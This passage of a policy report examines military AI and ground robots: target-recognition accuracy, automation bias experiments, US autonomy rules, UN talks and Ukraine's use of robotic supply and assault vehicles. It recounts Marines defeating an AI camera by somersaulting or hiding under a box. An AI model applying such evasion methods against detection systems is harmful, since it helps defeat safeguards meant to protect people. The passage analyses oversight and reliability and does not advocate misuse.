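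The few public evaluations suggest that such drops are realistic. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. An Air Force general described a worse case in 2021, which Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One. The Air Force had trained a program to find a missile seen at an angle. When the program looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its scores indicated 90 percent confidence and so would not have warned an operator of the errors.

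Both results are old for AI, and current software is probably better. But much of the problem is the data. According to Steckler, the Army officer in charge of supplying the service with trustworthy AI said in 2024 that its data was in "pretty tough shape," scattered and unlabeled. An army also has far fewer pictures of a new enemy vehicle under a camouflage net in a wet forest than of its own tanks in its own deserts, which it can photograph as often as it likes.

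People can use gaps in the training data to evade detection even better than vehicles can. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines tried to reach an AI camera undetected. The engineers had trained it for days on Marines walking around. Two of the Marines somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The camera detected none of them. A human guard would have been suspicious of the box because he had never seen one cross a field. The engineers could have added moving boxes to the training data, but only if somebody had thought of them first.

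Software can correctly identify a burned-out tank as a tank but still mistakenly select it as a target worth a missile. Similarly, a program that finds soldiers with perfect accuracy will also find those who have dropped their weapons or lie wounded, and attacking them is a war crime. Its accuracy at identifying soldiers therefore can't show whether it is safe to use against people. It would need a separate test for recognizing surrender and injury, with people who wave a shirt, crawl, or keep a rifle on their back because they are afraid to touch it.

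### How well do people check the machine?

A careful reviewer can make up for a mediocre system. In the first example, if he rejects nine out of ten false alarms, two of the 20 get through, compared with ten if he rejects only half. Safety then depends on how willing he is to disagree with the software.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in a 1999 paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with a computer that pointed out important events and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, even though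 gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a quick series of images, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the images without its symbol and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The participants were already unsure and couldn't look again, so they had reason to take advice, but a soldier who reviews a blurred thermal image is often in the same position.

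In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. A short course on a new targeting system could therefore teach soldiers just enough to make them rely on it too much.

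None of these experiments tested trained crews in combat, where the consequences of a mistake might make people more careful, or fear and fatigue might make them less careful. In the best-known wartime case, American Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet in 2003, killing three aviators. The system had misidentified both aircraft as missiles. Its crews had little time to decide and had learned to trust it.

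The time available to check each target matters as much as trust. An intelligence official cited by Steckler said the American military processed fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Anthropic's model Claude simplified the operators' work. If, hypothetically, 20 people each working an eight-hour shift had to check 5,000 targets, they would have less than two minutes for each. That may be enough for a rocket launcher in a field, but not for a house, where someone has to find out who else is inside.

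An army could measure the problem cheaply by inserting known false targets into the alerts during training and counting how many each reviewer approves. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. The count would be much better evidence of human control than a rule that someone has to press a button.

### The rules in force

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever weapon is used. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or at soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

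Software can help more with distinction than with proportionality. It may estimate how many people are in the apartment building next to a tank. But the value of destroying the tank depends on things a camera can't show, such as the commander's plan and whether the tank is blocking his only bridge or has run out of fuel. In practice a person has to make this judgment, either for each target or in advance for an area and a period of time. Judging in advance is sound only if little changes before the weapon fires.

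The main American rule on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This doesn't mean a human must approve every shot, although many people think it does. A commander can also exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version (and a coauthor of the aircraft study), told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

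The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The weapon must pass realistic tests, and people must be able to intervene if it starts to behave in unintended ways, a requirement that AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* highlights in its summary. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need the senior review. Neither do certain supervised defenses against sudden attacks, which can include guns that shoot down drones. ATLAS would have avoided the review because the gunner chose the target. The directive therefore gives developers a practical reason to keep a person in the last step, even if that person does little.

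These rules are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. It also holds commanders accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." The deadline passed on September 3, but no new version has become public, and a Military Times report on September 16 still treated the 2023 text as the rule in force. The revision could strengthen or weaken human control, since the memorandum sets no minimum for it.

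Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that largely accepts autonomous weapons but would require records of how they select targets, a way to stop them, and a database of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The records could matter most, because if a weapon keeps the data behind each choice of target, investigators can check how long a reviewer looked and what he could see.

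### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The talks made some progress in 2026. A draft from the convention's expert group, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would have had states refrain from acquiring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. It also included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control." The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, but governments read the wording differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey could join the consensus partly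 because the wording allowed that reading.

In November a UN arms conference in Geneva gave its expert group on autonomous weapons two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "instrument". It put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss chairman called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "Technology is moving faster than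 diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

An army that plans its robotic units for fiscal 2028 will probably design them before any new treaty exists. Until one does, each country decides for itself how much human control existing law requires.

### The dispute over human control

The official American position is that people decide whether to use lethal force. The Army has said this about ATLAS, and DARPA has said it about its vehicles at Fort Knox. Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that he wouldn't let AI make such decisions, according to Good Morning America. These statements describe practice and intentions, and a later president or secretary could change either without violating the 2023 directive.

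Some critics doubt that the human decision means much even now. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software, especially when supervising several systems. The experiments on automation bias support her. They also suggest a remedy, which is to give reviewers enough time and an independent source of evidence to check the machine against.

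Other critics worry about the institutions that are supposed to catch bad systems before soldiers get them. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. The administration also asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office, which the Senate draft would put in charge of testing autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes a budget watchdog who believes that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command exists to avoid oversight. Hegseth's stated reason is speed, and the Pentagon is slow at buying equipment. But target recognition is a poor place to save time on testing, because its failures don't show until conditions change, such as when it snows or the enemy uses decoys.

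Supporters of more autonomy reply that people set a low standard for machines to meet. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot doesn't feel fear or anger and needn't protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. A soldier who sees a figure holding something may have only a second to decide whether to risk his own life by waiting. This is a serious argument, but most of it applies equally to a remote-controlled robot, whose operator is also out of danger and can also wait. The argument supports autonomy only if software sees or judges better than the operator, and the public figures on tanks in the snow suggest that it doesn't.

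In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment despite a mistake of his own. In 2009 he was leading a Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but that a machine should not have made the decision. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at sea or high in the air, but not in close combat among civilians, because AI does not exercise judgment.

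His story is good evidence for using software as a second opinion, but weaker evidence for his claim that the limits of AI are permanent. The software he describes matches patterns of pixels, while newer models can describe a scene and reason about what people in it are doing. Steckler finds those models mostly in simulations and demonstrations. They are still too slow for the small computers on drones, but that is an engineering obstacle that may not last. Even if it is overcome, Ramos has a separate reason to want a human in charge. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and a program can't take responsibility in that way.

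CSIS accepts autonomy but wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include targeting software at a headquarters, because a drone sent to a target by this software only carries out a decision made elsewhere. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

CSIS is right about where the decisions are moving, and a robotic formation is a good example because one program may direct every gun in it. But CSIS's definition would still not cover software whose every suggestion a person approves in two seconds, which is the case that worries Mysyshyn. A rule for that case would have to specify what the reviewer sees, how many targets they review per hour, and how often they reject one.

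### Which targets the software can tell apart

The third assumption was that software can tell targets from other things. This holds best for large military equipment in the open, such as tanks, artillery and rocket launchers, when the software has been trained to recognize that type and the weather is good. Few civilian objects look like a self-propelled howitzer, so a mistake is more likely to waste ammunition on a decoy than to kill a bystander. The software could still target friendly vehicles when both sides use the same type, as Ukraine and Russia do with Soviet-designed tanks.

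Targeting software can flag trucks, pickups and buildings for a person to check, but it can't determine whether to shoot at them. Armies and civilians both use them, so whether one is a target depends on who is inside and what they are doing. A robot that reports them can still save a scout's life if someone has time to go through the false alarms.

No published test shows that software can reliably tell a fighter on foot from a civilian, or an armed soldier from one who is surrendering. A robot in a trench or a village will meet such people, so an army can send an armed robot there only while the robot's link to its operator holds and the operator has a clear picture and enough time to decide before each shot.

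## What has the war in Ukraine shown about ground robots?

The war in Ukraine has shown that ground robots can do much of an army's supply work near the front, even when people have to steer nearly all of them. Attacks by robots without infantry have worked a few times but remain rare. In the best-documented offensive with robots so far, infantry still had to go in and hold the ground.

Russia's earlier attempt to fight with a ground robot went badly. In Syria in 2018, it tried out the Uran-9, which weighs over 10 tons and carries a 30 mm cannon and antitank missiles. A Russian military research institute later reported that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings, they could steer it from only 300 to 500 meters away, although they had expected several kilometers. The cannon sometimes failed to fire, and the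 robot couldn't shoot accurately on the move.

Russia started the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, on the hardest job, which was finding and hitting targets. Ukraine's units mostly use cheap robotic carriers to bring water and ammunition to dugouts. Carriers don't have to find or hit anything, and a brief loss of contact usually only delays the delivery.

### How many missions, and who counts them

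Ukrainian units log their missions in DELTA, the army's digital map and command system. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) explains that each successful mission earns the unit "e-points," which it can spend on equipment in a government online market. Brave1, the government's defense technology program, compiled the table's November 2025 figure for *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the other figures, most of them in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) and *Robots at work* (2026).

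| Month | Missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,969 |
| August 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

All these numbers come from one side in the war. The e-points also give units a reason to log every mission they can, so some of the early growth may reflect better record-keeping. But a tenfold rise within a year is too large to be explained by record-keeping alone, and it is consistent with Ukraine's purchases. Ukraine's orders for ground robots passed 22,000 between January and July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). UNITED24 Media has links to the Ukrainian state, and its figure counts orders rather than deliveries. One manufacturer, Tencore, says it has delivered more than 4,000 robots to the armed forces.

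In the first half of 2026, missions by ground robots grew almost entirely because more units began using them. *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 by early June. The average works out to about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit wasn't using its robots more often.

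### What the robots do

Most missions are supply runs. The last kilometers before the front have become too dangerous for trucks because of small drones, especially FPV (first-person view) drones, which pilots steer into a target by live video. According to Farrell, ordinary vehicles can effectively no longer bring supplies, exchange troops or collect the wounded in this "kill zone". A ground robot carries 200 to 300 kg, the ministry reports in *Machines instead of people* (2026). If every mission in October had carried 250 kg of supplies, the robots would have moved roughly 250 metric tons a day along the whole front.

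Some units now depend on these deliveries. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes Col. Anatolii Kulykivskyi as saying that robots handle 70 percent of his brigade's frontline supply. A battalion commander, Andrii Kupriianov, put the share at about 80 percent for the Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Both men were describing their own side's success, and neither figure covers the entire Ukrainian army.

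Evacuation is a newer use of ground robots. In January 2026, Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that robots now collected casualties routinely, but had done so only sporadically six months before, according to the ministry's *Over 7,000 missions in January*. The ministry's totals combine evacuation with supply, so they don't show how often a robot carried a person. Robots have evacuated civilians too. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops rescue civilians using ground drone* describes how a unit of the Third Army Corps used a robot to bring four elderly people, one of them injured, out of a frontline town near Lyman and across a river.

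Robots also lay and clear mines, scout, launch drones and attack, but these missions are much less common. In July 2026 Tencore's cofounder Roman Tkachenko said that only "a very small number" of its robots had combat roles, though the number was growing every month (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*, 2026). His statement is more credible than most manufacturers' statements because a company that sells robots has little reason to play down their use in combat.

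### How many robots get destroyed

The mission counts include only successful missions, so they leave out a robot that hits a mine on its way to the front. They can't be used to calculate a loss rate, but they do allow a very rough upper limit. From January through July, the robots completed about 86,000 missions, or roughly four for each robot that Ukraine ordered in those months. If Ukraine had few robots in January and got few from other sources, it can't have lost more than about one robot for every four successful missions. The true rate is probably lower, since many of the ordered robots had not arrived or were still working.

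Individual robots can last far longer. The Lowy Institute mentions a Termit, Tencore's tracked carrier, that one unit sent out 18 times in a month. Only a robot that survives that long can become such an example, so it doesn't show how long robots last on average.

Ukraine has two conflicting figures for Russian ground robot losses. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares that claim with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally, which on November 23 stood at 3,213 since the full-scale invasion began in 2022. Crews can repair some robots after a hit, which might explain part of the gap, but such a large difference between two counts from the same army is reason to treat both as estimates.

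### How Ukraine organizes its robots

Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots, according to Farrell. Some smaller units have their own, such as the Da Vinci Wolves, a battalion in the 59th Brigade with a "Robotic Systems Service" led by a captain. The Third Army Corps has a regiment for uncrewed systems, called Kraken, whose operators carried out the civilian rescue near Lyman.

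These units can largely choose what they buy. By the middle of 2026, troops had used e-points to order robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias, very roughly $40 million. A unit that finds one type of robot useless can spend its points on another without waiting for a ministry to rewrite a requirement. Units also help adapt the machines. The commander interviewed in *Inside Ukraine’s First Combat Deployment Of Robotic Amphibious Vehicles* (Altman, 2026) explained how his unit's robots were designed or modified to fight on water as well as land. The drawback of having so much variety is that the army needs spare parts for many types of robot.

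By the first section's working test, the robot companies and battalions are autonomy-enabled formations in organization, since they would have no job without their machines. The brigades around them are harder to classify. Their infantry could still shoot without robots, but if robots bring 70 or 80 percent of the food, water and ammunition to forward positions, the infantry might not be able to stay there without them. Ukraine's brigades have come to depend on robots for supply, while most American experiments have put robots at the front of an attack.

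An operator usually drives the robot from a shelter some kilometers back, over a radio or satellite link, often with a drone overhead to watch the route. If the link fails, the robot stops and waits. Ground robots therefore survive jamming better than flying drones, which crash when they lose the signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*. The report's conclusion that ground robots are far more resistant to jamming is too strong, because a stopped robot delivers nothing and makes an easy target.

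This way of working takes a lot of people's time. The Termit that went out 18 times spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip. If every mission in October had taken that long, Ukraine would have needed more than 600 people each driving robots for eight hours every day, plus others to load the robots, repair them and watch the route.

### Two attacks without infantry

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using only uncrewed systems. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general, describes the attacking force in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* as dozens of UGVs and FPV drones. Some ground robots watched the enemy, some cleared mines, and others fired machine guns. Ryan points out that the vehicles needed human operators, so the attack was uncrewed but not autonomous. It is unclear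 whether infantry then occupied the positions.

An attack like this keeps people out of danger, so nearly all of the attackers would survive, but it doesn't necessarily need fewer people. If ground robots need three to six people per machine, as Ukraine's strike drones do, a hypothetical attack with 30 robots would take 90 to 180 people, as many as in an infantry company.

The second case took place near Kharkiv in the summer of 2025. Retired Gen. James Mingus, a former vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Lt. Col. Maggie Harris describe it in an article for the Modern War Institute. The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade first hit a fortified Russian position with explosive drones. A ground robot loaded with explosives then drove up and breached the defenses. When another robot approached, the Russian soldiers inside surrendered, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines.

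Mingus and Harris present this as soldiers surrendering "to machines," but it is equally true that they surrendered to the operators, who saw on a screen that the men had given up and held back the next robot. The operators could wait safely because a false surrender couldn't have hurt them.

Mingus and Harris don't say who occupied the position afterward. A robot can blow open a bunker, but someone has to search it, collect documents and wounded men, and stay there in case the Russians return. A robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute, comes closest to an exception. A robot can hold ground in the sense that it shoots at anyone who tries to cross it, but it probably can't stop a few men from slipping past in fog or hiding in a cellar.

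### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi is a better test because it lasted for months and changed the front line. Between March and October 2026, the Third Army Corps, which grew out of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, pushed parts of two Russian armies away from the town of Lyman and back across the Zherebets River. According to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026), the operation erased 18 months of Russian gains in that area.

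The robots brought supplies, evacuated the wounded, cleared mines and blew up bunkers. In July Russian sources circulated video of a heavy Ukrainian drone carrying a ground robot, which Axe calls apparently the first all-robot air assault. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*, the robots carried explosives and attacked Russian troops after landing. An airlift solves one of a ground robot's main problems, which is crossing the mined and watched ground in front of the enemy. But Kupriianov described only one such drop, so it may have been closer to an experiment than a regular tactic.

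Crewed forces did much of the rest. Axe writes that Ukrainian fighter jets and attack aircraft bombed targets behind the Russian front for months before the first ground attacks. In *Armored assaults aren't dead* (2026), he gives the main credit to infantry in armored trucks, who had to ride in and hold the ground after the robots had dealt with mines and bunkers. Gen. Rainey had wanted robots to go first in this way.

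How much ground the operation won is less certain. The corps claims 277 square kilometers, and *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) uses the same figure, while Axe gives about 34 square miles, or 88 square kilometers. The corps may be counting land that neither side firmly held before. Even the smaller gain was a success against a larger, dug-in enemy.

Vivaldi doesn't show how much of that success came from robots, because the corps used them together with aircraft, drones and armored infantry. The robots' most important job may have been carrying supplies. If Kupriianov's 80 percent figure is right, the corps could keep its forward troops supplied through months of fighting without sending trucks into the kill zone.

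A later attack near Lyman went worse. In early November, according to Russian sources cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, Ukraine sent 28 ground robots at Russian positions without any soldiers, armed with grenade launchers, antitank weapons and explosive charges. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. Russian sources have reasons to exaggerate the number of robots they defeated, but the result is plausible because ground robots are slow, and drone pilots can hunt them one by one when there are no infantry or air strikes to distract the pilots.

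Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine builds so many robots that a later attack like this one could succeed. He is right that Ukraine can replace the robots it lost, since it ordered about 100 a day in the first seven months of 2026. But Russia can replace its drones too, and a drone that destroys a robot usually costs less than the robot. More robots will help only if they come with something that stops the drones. Capt. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands the Da Vinci Wolves' robots, said in February that a ground robot armed against drones could be a "game changer," according to *DDAC 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026).

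### How much do the robots drive themselves?

People still steer most of Ukraine's ground robots, but self-driving ones have begun to work at the front. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports on a robot from the National Guard's 2nd Shostka Regiment that covered almost 20 km with no one steering. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser, and the robot followed the resulting 3D map while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. This supervised autonomy suits supply work because a supply robot repeatedly drives the same few routes.

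Driving a mapped route is also easier than what DARPA's RACER vehicles did in Texas, where the software had no earlier data about the ground. A stored map doesn't show new shell craters or mines, which is presumably one reason the crew kept watching. If a robot keeps to one mapped route, the enemy can also easily choose where to place a mine.

A few days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) covered a longer mission by the Achilles Brigade, with a driving kit from Tencore. Tencore called the mission the world's first operation of its kind, but in an interview published on November 11, it had said that its first combat mission, in the summer, was only "maybe" a world first. In *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First*, UNITED24 Media also claims a world first for a trip of nearly 20 km, probably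 the one Mukhina describes.

These claims to be first are mainly useful as evidence of how rare autonomous missions are. If even a tenth of October's missions had been autonomous, there would have been about 3,000, and nobody would have announced a single trip as a breakthrough in late November. Autonomy at the front in December 2026 is therefore about where robotic supply was in early 2025. It works, a few units have it, and it could spread quickly if it saves operators' time. A robot that drives itself for 17 hours would save a lot of that time even if someone still had to monitor it.

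### The Starlink restrictions of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their satellite connections in flight. This was mostly a speed limit on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, though news reports often called it an outage.

At the beginning of 2026, SpaceX began cutting off fast-moving Starlink terminals in the area because Russia had been using them to guide attack drones. Ukrainian forces could keep flying because their terminals had exempt Starshield accounts, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) and Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). In October the exemption stopped working properly. The two outlets disagree about the order of events, but between October 14 and 16 connections dropped at speeds ranging from about 60 to 160 km/h. Civilian terminals worked as before, according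 to RBC-Ukraine's *Чи працює Starlink для громадян та бізнесу в Україні* (2026).

Ukraine's Defense Ministry announced on October 15 that the system was working again, but a 160 km/h speed limit remained. In late November, a senior Ukrainian officer said the limit applied only above Russian-held land, according to *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). Reuters' sources traced the original order to the White House. In Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026), Musk says the US military and ultimately the president were responsible, while an anonymous White House official denies any involvement. SpaceX later told Ukraine that there was a technical problem and that no restrictions were in place.

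The limit seriously hampered Ukraine's aerial drones. Interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and Ukraine lost many of its longer-range strike drones or canceled their missions. Ground robots should have been nearly unaffected, because even the fastest public speed in DARPA's RACER program, 48 km/h, is below the lowest reported cutoff, and Ukraine's supply robots are much slower. October was also the supply robots' record month. A few bad days might not show up in a monthly total, and some robots may have waited for drones that couldn't fly, but the restrictions clearly didn't stop robotic supply. Brig. Gen. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, said the restrictions had affected military operations only briefly.

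Ukraine was lucky that the restriction was only a speed limit, which spared slow-moving robots. A complete shutdown would have cut off every robot that relied on Starlink, though units with other radio links could have kept some moving, probably over shorter distances. Russia had spent years trying to jam Starlink, and then someone on the American side degraded it overnight without warning. If an army relies on robots for supply and steers them through another country's satellites, that country can affect whether the army's soldiers get ammunition.

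### Russia's robots and countermeasures

Russia uses ground robots for much the same reason as Ukraine, since Ukrainian drones have made Russian supply routes just as dangerous. If Ukraine hit several thousand Russian robots in 2026, as it claims, Russia must have sent at least that many forward. Ukraine also claims that these losses force Russia to use soldiers and armored vehicles for supply runs instead. That would be a significant success, but outsiders can't easily check it.

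Both armies counter ground robots mainly with weapons and equipment they already have in large numbers. Drone pilots search the supply routes and attack whatever moves. Both sides also mine these routes, and electronic warfare units try to cut the robots' links to their operators. Because neither army needs a special antirobot weapon, robots are unlikely to surprise an enemy for long. Operators respond by moving the robots at night or in fog, changing routes and sending several cheap robots instead of one good one.

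### Does the evidence apply to other armies?

Ryan sees the war as the first generation of "Robotic Ground Combat." In 2018 he predicted that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. Ukraine ordered that many in seven months of 2026, so his view deserves some attention. But four conditions in Ukraine make robots look better than they might elsewhere, or at least different.

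The front in Ukraine moves slowly, so operators can learn a supply route in detail, and a unit has time to scan it with a laser before a robot drives it. An army that advances 30 km in a day would move beyond the ground it had mapped, and would probably leave its robots behind. For that kind of war, RACER's attempts to drive over unknown ground are more relevant than Ukraine's mapped routes, although RACER's vehicles have never come under enemy fire.

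Ground robots are especially useful in Ukraine because small drones are so common there. A hypothetical robot that fails on one trip in five would be a poor replacement for a truck on a safe road, but an excellent one where the truck wouldn't arrive at all. An army would gain much less from robots against an enemy with few drones. But the United States is mainly preparing for Russia and China, which can both build enormous numbers of drones, so robots would probably be useful to it for the same reason.

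Neither side controls the air. Ukrainian operators can work for weeks from shelters a few kilometers behind the front, although Russian bombs and drones hunt for them. An opponent that controlled the air could attack their workshops and antennas much more thoroughly. An army that controls the air, as the United States usually expects to, has other ways to destroy a bunker and might need fewer exploding robots. Vivaldi suggests that air strikes and robots go together, since the ground attack there followed months of air strikes.

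Ukraine is also short of soldiers, so it will accept slow and unreliable machines if they save people. Biletskyi, a commander who strongly favors robots, has forecast that units with many of them could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. Vivaldi relied heavily on infantry, and it doesn't show whether his corps has reached the 30 percent reduction.

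Publicity also distorts the record. Ukrainian brigades compete for recruits and donations, and manufacturers want orders, so both release videos of robots that succeed. The failed attack by 28 robots became known through Russian sources. Nobody outside the two armies knows how many robot assaults failed without a video, so Lyptsi and the surrender near Kharkiv prove that such attacks can work but are weak evidence of how often they do. The supply figures are stronger evidence, because tens of thousands of missions a month are hard to stage. Ukraine's brigades must also know roughly how many robots they lose, since they keep ordering replacements. Their loss records would be more useful than all the videos to an army deciding whether to copy them.

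## How would reconnaissance and fires change?

Drones and robots let scouts find the enemy from a distance, and software can remove much of the delay between finding a target and firing at it. The US Army tested both in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, but it may have barely combined them. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that the soldiers it interviewed either said their drones weren't connected to the new command network or didn't know whether they were. Anduril, which makes one of the drones, said its model was connected.

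### How scouts work

Armored scouts traditionally divide the work between "hunters" and "killers." The hunters get out of a Bradley fighting vehicle, walk to a ridge and look for the enemy, and the Bradley then comes forward to shoot. This is slow and puts the hunters within range of the enemy they find.

At Project Convergence Capstone 6, the July exercise, cavalry scouts from the 4th Infantry Division often sent drones ahead instead. One drone would find a target and another would attack it, though some models could do both. One platoon, down to a single Bradley, hid in a valley and used a drone to knock out vehicles as they drove past.

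The soldiers flew their drones much shorter distances than the manufacturers advertise. Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles for its Bolt-M, but one sergeant had flown it less than half that far. Some drones overheated, ridges blocked signals, and jamming disturbed the video until operators flew higher. The scouts also shared the airspace with the rest of the division, so they could fly only during short periods.

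Weight was another problem. On the first day, a team carried a drone's case and 11 batteries to an observation post, which exhausted everyone. After that, the team carried only two batteries, which cut most of the drone's flying time. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian operators mostly stay in one place and don't have to carry so much. An army that plans to advance will need vehicles to carry its drones, which will bring back the noise and dust that give scouts away.

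Some of these difficulties may have come from inexperience, since one manufacturer said the operators had received very little training. The ridges would still cause problems for well-trained operators.

One operator may soon be able to fly several scouting drones. Breaking Defense reports that a brigade's reconnaissance company flew three to five per operator in Montana, after an earlier attempt with three "didn't work that well." The brigade wants 15 to 30.

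### Ground sensors, small robots and launched effects

A sensor on the ground can monitor an area for days or weeks, while a small drone has to land for a fresh battery. The sensor may be a microphone, a vibration detector or a small camera beside a road, and it saves power by transmitting only when something passes. It can't follow what it detects, and vibrations alone won't show whether a vehicle is a tank or a heavy truck. The most useful places for sensors are often too dangerous for soldiers to reach, so robots could put them there.

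One candidate is the FireAnt, a four-wheeled robot from Swarmbotics AI that weighs about 70 pounds and can carry cameras, jamming equipment or a warhead. *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a video of a Bradley carrying five FireAnts on its side during Pegasus Charge 3, a 1st Cavalry Division exercise. A crew could stop behind a hill and send the robots over it to scout or to attack tanks at close range.

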